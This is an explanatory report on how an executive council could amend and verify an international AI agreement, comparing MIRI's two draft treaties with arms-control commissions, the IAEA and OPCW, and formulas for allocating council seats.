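# Executive councils with power to amend and verify international AI agreements: design options and precedents

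## What an executive council is and why an AI agreement might need one

An executive council is a small standing body of states that governs an international agreement between meetings of all its parties. Many treaty organisations have one, under various names. Because the full membership typically meets only about once a year, a smaller body is needed to supervise the permanent staff, oversee the budget and decide what to do when one state suspects another of cheating. Two recent proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence would also give a council the less usual job of changing the agreement's limits as the technology develops.

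### The usual three organs

A typical treaty organisation has three organs. The conference of the parties is the meeting of all states bound by the agreement, usually with one vote each. It sets policy, passes the budget and elects the executive council. The council carries out that policy and makes the decisions that cannot wait for the next conference. The technical body, a permanent expert staff under a director-general, does the daily work, which in an arms-control treaty means monitoring and inspections.

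The World Health Organization (WHO) is a familiar example. Its World Health Assembly is the supreme decision-making body, its Executive Board puts the Assembly's decisions into effect, and its Director-General heads the organisation, according to WHO's *Governance*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and monitors the destruction of stockpiles, has the same three-part structure. So does the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

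A conference in which every party votes can represent the whole membership, but it is slow. An executive council can meet at short notice, although most of the states bound by its decisions have no seat on it.

### Two drafts of an AI agreement

The two proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, dates from September 2025 and accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It proposes a council of fifteen members and is called "the fifteen-member draft" here. Two months later, four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and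 colleagues, 2025). This version, "the two-member draft", initially limits the council to the United States and China.

Both texts are meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, provisionally defined as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows exactly when further progress would produce such a system, the parties would also give up activities that materially advance toward it until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

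The organs differ more than the aims do. (A challenge inspection, in the table, is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site.)

| | Fifteen-member draft | Two-member draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Meeting of all parties** | Conference of the Parties: sets policy, adopts the budget, elects council members, revises annexes | Not an organ; a review conference every three years |
| **Executive council** | Approves challenge inspections, appoints the director-general, oversees the technical body, recommends policy and budget | Approves challenge inspections, appoints the director-general, oversees the technical body, decides policy and budget |
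| **Technical body** | Technical Secretariat | Coalition Technical Body |
| **Who pays the regular budget** | All parties, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members |

The fifteen-member draft closely resembles the OPCW's arrangement and uses the same names for its organs. The two-member draft drops the conference and moves its main powers to the council. A third state that joined would take on all the obligations but have no vote on policy, though the council could invite it to a session, let it speak and show it sensitive information. Scher and colleagues defend this design by arguing that the agreement can respond faster when fewer parties must agree to a change, and that no AI agreement would work without the United States and China. They write that their council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", meaning the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, but the board belongs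 to the IAEA. The resemblance is also weak, because the IAEA's board sits under a general conference of all member states.

The technical body is nearly the same in both drafts. It starts with seven divisions, including ones for tracking chips, checking what they are doing, and controlling research. The director-general serves a four-year term, renewable once, and has one unusual power, which makes sense only given how the drafts define their limits.

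### What the limits measure

Both drafts state their limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of calculations used to produce an AI system. Both define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. This includes initial training on a large dataset, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. AI chips are specialised integrated circuits designed primarily for these computations, but the definition also includes hardware built for other purposes that could be effectively repurposed. A training threshold is the number of FLOP above which a run needs monitoring or becomes illegal.

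The two-member draft sets two main thresholds for training runs. Developers need no permission for runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP. For runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, the state must report the run beforehand, with the code, the data and a FLOP estimate, and inspectors from the United States and China must both approve it in writing at the site. The agreement prohibits runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. It also prohibits additional training of existing models if that training uses more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. Many existing models took more than $10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and a treaty cannot withdraw the ones that developers have already released openly.

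The fifteen-member draft uses the same numbers but a more lenient procedure. If the agency has not answered after thirty days, the developer may go ahead unless the agency has given notice that it needs more time.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban's threshold slightly below the training compute of the best systems of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, was trained with about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had already passed $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025.

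Numerical caps are common in arms control. One precedent that Scher and colleagues cite is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty only partly supports their case, because a kiloton measures the explosion itself, and 150 kilotons is the same blast in any decade. FLOP measure the computation that goes into a model, not what the model can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they use computation as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a new system will be able to do.

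### Why the limits would have to move

The trouble with the proxy is that it drifts. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. A run of $C$ FLOP then achieves, $t$ years after signature, what would have taken

$$C \times 3^{t}$$

If training becomes three times more efficient each year, a ceiling fixed at $10^{24}$ FLOP permits the equivalent of $3 \times 10^{24}$ after one year and $9 \times 10^{24}$ after two. After a little over four years, a run of just under $10^{22}$ FLOP, which needs no approval, can match a run that was forbidden when the ceiling was set. Limits also loosen before an agreement is signed. On the same trend, the thresholds that MIRI proposed in late 2025 were already about three times looser in capability terms by the end of 2026.

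To hold AI capability constant, a council would have to cut every limit by two-thirds each year, including the one on hardware. Both drafts require states to declare and monitor any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold restricts small unmonitored clusters to little more than small training runs, because 16 H100s running at a realistic but optimistic rate take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$.

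If that limit were cut by two-thirds each year, it would fall to about five H100s after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an abridged account of the two-member draft from May 2026, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. Inspectors would therefore have to start checking people's home computers around the fourth year. Scher and colleagues also foresee the limit reaching consumer computers, but do not say when. They are unsure whether monitoring these computers is possible, and firmly believe that it should not be done.

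This is why both drafts restrict research into better algorithms as well as training, and why the case for a rule-changing council depends a good deal on how well the research restrictions work. Fixed thresholds might be enough for a long time if the restrictions stopped algorithmic progress completely. If the restrictions failed completely, a council could keep lowering the thresholds for three or four years, after which it could lower them no further. A council is most useful between these extremes, where progress continues slowly or comes in jumps.

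Sudden jumps in progress are harder for a treaty to handle than a steady trend. If progress were always steady, the treaty could schedule cuts to its thresholds in advance, say by two-thirds every January, and would not need a body to decide them. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, by itself reduced the number of operations needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could arrive with little warning. A new way of building AI that needed few specialised chips would be a bigger problem, because it would fall outside the thresholds altogether. The treaty's definitions would then need rewriting as well as its figures, and enforcement might become much more difficult.

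The director-general therefore has the unusual power to change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster covered, or the boundary of forbidden research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A conference that meets once a year is poorly suited to approving changes that quickly, though it can call special sessions.

The technical staff could set thresholds quickly enough without a council above them. But a threshold determines which companies may train which systems, and Scher and colleagues expect the powerful states to join only if the arrangement suits their security and economic interests. Such a state seems very unlikely to let an international civil servant set the threshold for longer than thirty days.

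A power to change limits can also be used to loosen them. Article IV in both drafts lets the technical body "modify" the thresholds without specifying whether it may raise or lower them, and there are legitimate reasons to allow some increases. The annotations to the fifteen-member draft describe its numbers as guesses that need further study. Both drafts also allow carve-outs for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, some of them above $10^{24}$ FLOP. The fifteen-member draft requires a two-thirds vote of the council for a carve-out, while in the two-member draft the technical body grants it and either council member can strike it down. Designers of such a body should probably worry at least as much about commercial pressure on these clauses as about the council tightening limits too slowly.

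### Where matters stood in late 2026

No government has adopted either draft. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. MIRI responds that many policies lack political will until they suddenly gain it, for example after a near miss or a surge of public support. In the annotations to the fifteen-member draft, its drafters say that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that they expect several separate treaties to cover the same issues in practice.

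On 16 July 2026, 29 states, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a different sort of organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that is to promote cooperation and global governance on AI. The Straits Times, in *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, named Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

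Five more states, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had said that there were 38 founding members and that China was the first to approve the agreement, according to the financial news outlet Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement the same month, and its foreign ministry published the text, according to the Russian business site Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

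Official Chinese accounts do not present the organisation as a regulator. The state news agency Xinhua, in 新华网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), called it a platform for exchange and cooperation that will place no unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. Its first priority is to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. Xinhua's report mentions, but does not describe, the organs and decision procedure set by the agreement. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Supporting open-source AI is hard to reconcile with MIRI's plans, because inspectors cannot recall a model once it is openly released. An organisation with these tasks, whatever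 its organs, has no training limits for a council to revise or bans for inspectors to check.

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, reported that China had not publicly endorsed the idea at that point, and that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had kept export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of the proposed discussions. It was unclear which agencies would run the system or what would trigger an alert, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Security experts from both countries had separately called for a dedicated military hotline, so that neither side would mistake an accidental or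 unauthorised act by an AI for a deliberate attack, but neither government had publicly endorsed that idea.

TechSpot also relayed an account from unnamed sources that US forces had come close to intercepting a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, after an intelligence report wrongly suggested it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim had started as a chatbot's mistake.

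Bessent's proposal got further than the hotline. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The next exchange was due by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

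A channel of this kind resembles an early step in the staged path that MIRI proposes. In the first stage, the two countries jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each begins to track its own chips. In the second, they set up secure lines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials and give advance notice of major training runs. They negotiate limits that each can verify only after that. The September agreement therefore supplies one part of the second stage without the chip tracking from the first.

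Trump did not present the AI safety channel as a step toward limits either. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the country led China by a year or more and that he was "not looking to open it up". Under the two-member draft, Chinese inspectors would work inside American data centres and approve each training run.

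## Choosing between a commission of the parties and an inspection agency

Two states that limit each other's AI training need at least a forum to argue about what the limits mean and whether each side is keeping to them. The simplest is a consultative commission, which has no staff of its own and in which the parties to a treaty settle questions of compliance and implementation only by agreement. A more elaborate option is an inspection agency like the IAEA or the OPCW, which has a governing council of states and a permanent staff that includes inspectors.

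Washington and Moscow chose commissions for their nuclear treaties with each other. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiating team for the 2010 New START treaty, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) that every American nuclear arms control treaty has had one. The commissions' record is long enough to show what such a body can do for an AI agreement and where it would probably fail.

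### The Standing Consultative Commission

The first commission served the two SALT I agreements of 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers. The two governments set up the commission by memorandum in December 1972, and it first met in May 1973. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. The commissioners took turns presiding, and each government paid its own costs. The commission had to meet at least twice a year, normally in Geneva, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

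These rules are in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified record of a hearing with Robert Buchheim, the serving US commissioner, and Sidney Graybeal, a former commissioner. The commissioners had little freedom to decide for themselves. *National Security Decision Memorandum 252* (1974), a White House order, relayed instructions that the President had personally approved, including permission to accept a particular joint draft.

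The commission worked in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Buchheim credited this rule with much of the commission's success because it let the two sides be fairly candid. Graybeal added that they could clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that the agreements were failing. But according to Graybeal, the negotiating record made clear that no commissioner could stop his own government from publishing. The United States released a paper on Soviet compliance in February 1978, and the Soviet side objected the following month.

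The commission could discuss amendments but could not make them. Its power was mainly over details the treaties had left open. The ABM Treaty, for example, required each side to dismantle excess systems under "agreed procedures" and left the commission to agree on them, which took thirteen months from its first session. On 3 July 1974 the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed two sets of procedures in Moscow, one for missile defences and one for offensive weapons. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing Replacement, Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof*, which covers missile defences, requires that the other side be able to detect any reactivation with its own satellites and other remote sensing ("national technical means"), and that reactivating a dismantled unit take about as long as building a new one.

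The parties soon had to apply the procedures for offensive weapons. By early 1976 the Soviet Union was due to dismantle 51 old launchers to make room for new ones on submarines, and it was late with 41 of them. The United States was about to complain when the Soviet side admitted the delay and promised to finish by 1 June. The Soviet side also accepted an American demand that no more submarines carrying replacement launchers begin sea trials until then, and it kept both promises.

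The Soviet Union also made complaints. From 1973, American crews working on missile silos covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, and the Soviet side objected that these hid the silos from its satellites. The United States maintained that the shelters only kept the weather out, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979.

The commission did worse where the treaty was unclear. The interim agreement restricted "heavy" missiles, but the negotiators had never agreed how big a heavy missile was. When the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missiles it replaced, the United States raised the matter in the commission in early 1975. The two commissioners had no authority to supply the missing definition. The negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, settled the question with limits on weight.

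Buchheim and Graybeal had both led the American side of the commission and testified while the Senate was considering SALT II, so they had reason to present the commission's record favourably. Still, the 1976 case involved numbers and deadlines that each side could check by satellite. This reliance on satellites also makes it only a partial guide for AI. A satellite can photograph a half-dismantled silo and may well find a large data centre, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one.

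The same commission was much less useful once relations worsened, although its rules had not changed. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration heavily played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, and that press allegations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion even harder.

### The missile dispute that a commission could not settle

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed about 2,700 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?*. The treaty's forum, the Special Verification Commission, began with two members and had five after the Soviet Union broke up: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

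Reif (2016) reports in *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute* that the commission's mandate was to resolve questions of compliance and to agree on measures to make the INF Treaty more viable and effective. The commission could also approve limited technical changes. Article XIII of the treaty, quoted in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016), required the parties to meet if either side asked, but for a long time neither did. The right to inspect ended in 2001, and after a session in 2003 the commission did not meet again for thirteen years.

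In October 2016 the United States called a session because it believed that Russia had tested a forbidden ground-launched cruise missile. All five delegations met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November, according to the U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016). Arms Control Today, a specialist magazine, noted the next year that the department had at first given no details of the discussion. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violations involving missile defences and drones. The two sides made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). By February 2017 the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

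The commission had no way to find out who was right. By 2016 it had only American intelligence, much of it secret, and a Russian denial. Independent inspectors from an international agency might not have got near the missile either, since Russia could have refused to admit them. But that refusal would have given other governments some evidence, which the commission could not provide.

A treaty can still work when some complaints remain unsettled. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar commission, and both sides had brought compliance disputes to it that were still open when the treaty expired in December 2009. Still, the US government found that Russia had kept to the central limits for all fifteen years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*. The INF dispute was different because it concerned that treaty's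 central ban.

### What New START's commission could change

New START, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission consisted of an American and a Russian delegation, each led by a commissioner. The treaty required at least two sessions a year, in Geneva, unless both sides agreed otherwise. The commission's discussions were confidential, but its written agreements were not, unless the commission decided otherwise.

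The commission could change the treaty's protocol and its annexes, which contained the detailed rules on inspections and notifications, as long as the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". The U.S. State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010) states explicitly that any other change needed a formal amendment, which had to be ratified like the treaty itself. The START I and INF commissions had similar powers over technical matters.

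In practice the commission's decisions were minor. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) covers demonstrations of equipment for playing back telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. A February 2014 agreement required American crews to measure the position of a cover on the Trident II missile while Russian inspectors watched, and the average of two readings had to fall within three centimetres of a benchmark. In October 2015 the commission replaced one sentence of the protocol to change the deadline for an annual discussion of telemetry. In April 2017 it revised the list of radiation detectors that American inspectors could use.

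Each of these agreements took effect on signature, so a commission can act quickly once the parties agree. Getting them to agree takes longer, and as of 2017 nobody had tried to use this procedure for anything as important as the number of warheads.

Under the same rule, an AI commission could change the form states use to report training runs, or the instruments inspectors may carry into a data centre. It could not lower the $10^{24}$ FLOP ceiling, because the ceiling is an obligation. The rule would therefore prevent the changes that MIRI wants a council to make.

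Some changes would be hard to classify as technical or substantive. New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. A new counting rule for bombers would have changed the size of the permitted arsenal without changing the limit of 1,550 warheads. AI limits have the same weakness. The two-member draft counts operations either in the number format the developer uses or as their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever count is higher. If a commission dropped the first method as a technical simplification, some developers could train larger systems under the same ceiling. A treaty that copies New START's rule should therefore specify which definitions count as substantive.

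### How New START's commission ended

The United States and Russia agreed to suspend both inspections and commission meetings during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission was due to meet in Egypt that November, but Russia called the meeting off, at first describing it as postponed and later refusing to set a new date because of American conduct over the war in Ukraine.

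In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not let American inspectors into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) also cites unsatisfactory implementation of parts of the treaty. In March 2023 the United States proposed an emergency session of the commission, which Russia promptly rejected.

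The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) calls Russia's suspension of the treaty legally invalid and holds Russia solely responsible for the commission's missed sessions. This position made no practical difference, since a two-party commission cannot meet with one party absent. Other parts of the treaty stopped as a result. For example, the two sides exchanged no telemetry on missile launches, because the commission had to decide each year how many launches the exchange would cover.

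Russia kept saying that it would respect the limit of 1,550 warheads, and it may largely have done so. The U.S. State Department was highly confident that Russia did not go far over the limit in 2024, but thought that it might have exceeded it by a small number of warheads for part of the year. In December 2024 Russia repeated its promise but declined to discuss American doubts about its compliance. By then, the forum in which the two sides were supposed to settle such doubts was no longer functioning.

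New START expired on 5 February 2026, which also ended its commission. The commission had written its numbered agreements to last only as long as the treaty. President Putin had offered to keep the central limits for another year, but President Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). CFR recommends that the United States seek a similar standing forum in a new agreement.

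### What an agency adds, and what it costs

The states on the IAEA's board and the OPCW's executive council send representatives who follow instructions from their capitals, just as the commissioners did, and this limits the agencies' independence. Unlike the commissions, though, these councils can decide by vote, so one unwilling member cannot hold up everything. The agencies also have staff who work for the organisation and carry on between meetings, even when two important members are barely speaking. In June 2018, the OPCW's member states voted over Russia's objection to have the staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. A consultative commission could not have given that order, because Russia would have had to agree to it.

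Agencies can also handle far more sites than commissions can. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities, and that states have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities to the OPCW. But an agency still needs a state to let its inspectors in. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and the agency's board had no way to send them back.

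An inspection agency has two drawbacks: member states must share the cost of a permanent staff, and more people learn secrets. Washington and Moscow never asked an international agency to count their deployed warheads. Under the INF and START treaties, each side sent its own inspectors to the other's sites, and the findings stayed between the parties. The United States and China might well want the same arrangement for their most advanced data centres, where inspectors would be close to valuable commercial secrets and possibly military ones.

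However, an AI agreement would produce much more daily work than a nuclear agreement between two governments. The two-member draft requires every state to find and register its large chip clusters within 120 days and to update the register at least every 90 days. States must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the technical body must approve each transfer. Private companies own many of these chips, and the clusters are in many countries. Two delegations that meet in Geneva twice a year could not process these requests, even if they worked well together.

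*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, describes methods for checking AI commitments. These methods vary in maturity and still need research and testing. The researchers want the United States and China to find ways of developing such tools that both can trust. A commission could agree that this technical work should happen, but it would have to leave the work to national laboratories.

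### Where the two drafts fit

The table compares the commissions and agencies with MIRI's two proposals.

| | Consultative commissions | IAEA and OPCW | Fifteen-member draft | Two-member draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standing staff** | None; each government sends a delegation | Permanent international staff | Permanent Technical Secretariat | Permanent Coalition Technical Body |
| **Own inspectors** | None; states use their own satellites or inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes, alongside US and Chinese inspectors |
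| **Who decides** | The parties, by agreement | A council of member states, by vote if necessary | A council of five permanent and ten elected members | The United States and China, by consensus |
| **Speed** | Months or years to agree; immediate effect afterwards | Staff work daily; the council meets several times a year | Director-general can change limits at once; council has 30 days to approve | Same as the fifteen-member draft |
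| **Cost** | Low; each side pays for its own delegation | High; all members share it | High; all parties share it | High; council members pay |
| **Dependence on relations between the main powers** | Complete; either side can stop the meetings | Partial; no state can block a vote alone, but any state can refuse inspectors | Depends on what the five permanent members can block | Nearly complete for the council, less for the staff |

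The fifteen-member draft is an agency on the OPCW's pattern. The two-member draft is harder to classify. The precedents cited for it include the IAEA's board and the INF and START treaties, under which each party did its own verification. The treaties are the better fit, because a council of two states that must agree on every active decision is much closer to the Standing Consultative Commission than to a board that can outvote any of its members. Unlike the old commissions, however, the council would have a technical body under it, so the draft is in effect a consultative commission with an inspection agency attached.

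There is a good case for this combination. The technical body can do the daily work that a commission cannot, while the United States and China keep the control that they would probably insist on. They also run their own verification in parallel, so neither has to rely on the agency's findings. The draft makes an important improvement on the old commissions by letting many of the technical body's decisions stand unless the United States or China objects, whereas New START's commission could do nothing until both sides agreed.

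The design is weakest if one of the two parties stops attending the council, as Russia did under New START in 2022. The technical body would still have its inspectors, chip register and director-general, which is much more than New START had left. But the council could not approve a challenge inspection or appoint a new director-general. An emergency cut to a training threshold would lapse after thirty days because the council could not approve it. The council also could not adopt a new budget, and the staff would eventually run out of money because the council's members are the only funders.

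The thirty-day limit looks tight even when relations between the parties are good. The Standing Consultative Commission took thirteen months to agree on how to dismantle weapons that both sides had already promised to give up. An AI council would have thirty days to decide whether to keep a new restriction on its members' companies, possibly based on evidence that only one member had seen.

Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. The founding agreement could set several years of funding in advance, keep the last budget in force until the council adopts another, and let the director-general stay on until a successor is in place. These provisions would keep the staff employed and the records up to date during a dispute, so the two countries would not have to rebuild the system from scratch afterwards. They would not get the agency into a data centre if the government there refused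 access.

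## Deciding which states get seats

A council's founding text has to name its members or set rules for choosing them, and mistakes are hard to correct later. Governments have argued about seats on the IAEA's board since 1955, and the last enlargement they agreed on, in 1999, had still not taken effect in 2026.

MIRI's two drafts allocate seats in opposite ways. In the fifteen-member draft, *Article III* reserves five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France. The conference of the parties elects the other ten members to two-year terms, five each year. The draft calls for fair regional representation but leaves the details to an annex.

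The two-member draft gives no criteria for admitting a third member alongside the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that states with significant power, or with particular leverage over AI development, may join the council later, but they leave the choice to negotiation. The founders would have reasons both to admit and to refuse any candidate, because a new member would contribute to the budget but would also gain a veto.

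### Five existing formulas

Drafters who want a rule instead of a negotiation have several to copy.

| Body | Seats | Formula | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN Security Council** | 15 | Five named permanent members; ten elected by region for two years | The UN Charter names the five; the General Assembly elects the ten |
| **IAEA Board of Governors** | 35 | Thirteen members "most advanced" in nuclear technology, worldwide or in their region; 22 elected by region for two years | The outgoing board designates the thirteen; the general conference elects the 22 |
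| **OPCW Executive Council** | 41 | Regional quotas, with 16 seats meant for the largest chemical industries; two-year terms | Regional groups put forward members; the conference elects them |
| **Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)** | 36 | Eleven states of chief importance in air transport; twelve that contribute most to air navigation facilities; thirteen for regional balance | The assembly, every three years |
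| **Antarctic Treaty consultative parties** | 29 in 2025 | Twelve original signatories, plus states that do substantial research in Antarctica | Existing consultative parties, by consensus |

The Security Council's rule is the easiest to apply, but it becomes outdated. The Council's list of permanent members dates from 1945, and Germany, Japan and India have campaigned for permanent seats for decades without success. An AI treaty that copied the list would give Russia a permanent seat and require Japan, South Korea and India to stand for election.

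ICAO sorts states by their importance to aviation, but even the most important ones have to win a vote. Russia lost its seat in the top category in 2022.

The Antarctic Treaty gives its original signatories a permanent right to take part in decisions. A state that joins later has that right only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. This rule suits a treaty that is partly meant to encourage research, but a similar rule could backfire in an AI agreement. If states qualified by training large models, they would earn votes by doing what the agreement restricts. It would make more sense to count contributions to verification, such as trained inspectors and monitoring equipment.

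The OPCW allocates seats on its Executive Council by region and chemical industry. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives nine seats each to Africa and Asia, ten to western European and other states, seven to Latin America and the Caribbean, and five to eastern Europe. One further seat rotates between Asia and Latin America. In each region, some seats go "as a rule" to the states with the most significant chemical industries, judged by internationally published data. The western group has five such seats, Asia four, Africa and Latin America three each, and eastern Europe one. Every party also has the right to serve in rotation, so small states can expect a turn eventually.

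The IAEA's rule is probably the closest fit for AI because it ties seats to a technology. Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of source materials, chiefly uranium. If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the board also designates the most advanced member from that region. Twenty of the elected seats have fixed regional shares, from five for Latin America down to one for the Far East, and two more are not tied to a single region. A state cannot hold an elected seat for two terms in a row, but the board can designate the same "most advanced" states every year.

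The statute does not define "most advanced", and the members have never agreed on a definition. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), by Noah Mayhew of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, traces the dispute through the agency's archives. During the drafting of the statute in 1956, Egypt argued that states claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. Belgium, then a principal producer of source material, wanted guaranteed seats for producers. In 1982 Spain proposed ranking states by nuclear generating capacity, which the agency would verify, but the members did not adopt the idea.

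A working group tested six formulas in 1988: the number of member states in each region, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of source material, and financial contribution. It concluded that no single factor could produce an ideal board. An expert group in the 1990s nearly agreed on a list of criteria but could not agree how much each should count.

In practice, the sitting board decides which states are most advanced, and it has not always done so on technical grounds. In 1977 it designated Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the more developed nuclear industry but was isolated over apartheid.

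### Who is "most advanced" in AI?

A treaty could replace "atomic energy" with "artificial intelligence" and "source materials" with "AI chips". Which states got seats would then depend on what the council counted.

Computing capacity is the most obvious measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset in March 2025 and China about 15%. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's machines, and the shares have probably changed since, but the gap between these two states and the rest is very large. Even if the next eight states held all of the remaining 10%, they would average 1.25% each. A single large data centre, such as the one American companies and the Emirati firm G42 are building in Abu Dhabi, could move its host country from outside the top ten into third place.

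American companies would run many of the chips in Abu Dhabi, so the result also depends on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. Counting by location would help the United Arab Emirates qualify, while counting by owner would credit many of those chips to the United States, which would qualify without them.

If states are ranked by their leading AI developers, the United States and China again come first. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was around six months behind the American leaders, and that the next competitor outside the two countries was probably a couple of years behind. France (home of Mistral), South Korea and Canada would each have a good claim to a place among the ten. Britain's claim depends largely on whether Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company, counts as British.

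Ranking states by their role in chip production gives a very different list. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies other equipment and materials. Britain and France rank much lower on this list, and the Emirates does not appear on it.

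The table applies the three measures to the ten worldwide seats. Its entries below the top two are rough judgements because the differences between the other states are small and change quickly.

| | Computing capacity | Leading developers | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Seat | Seat | Seat |
| **China** | Seat | Seat | Seat |
| **Taiwan** | Doubtful | Doubtful | Ranks first, but has no recognised statehood |
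| **South Korea** | Likely | Likely | Seat |
| **Japan** | Likely | Likely | Seat |
| **Netherlands** | Doubtful | Unlikely | Seat, if chipmaking equipment counts |
| **France** | Likely | Seat | Doubtful |
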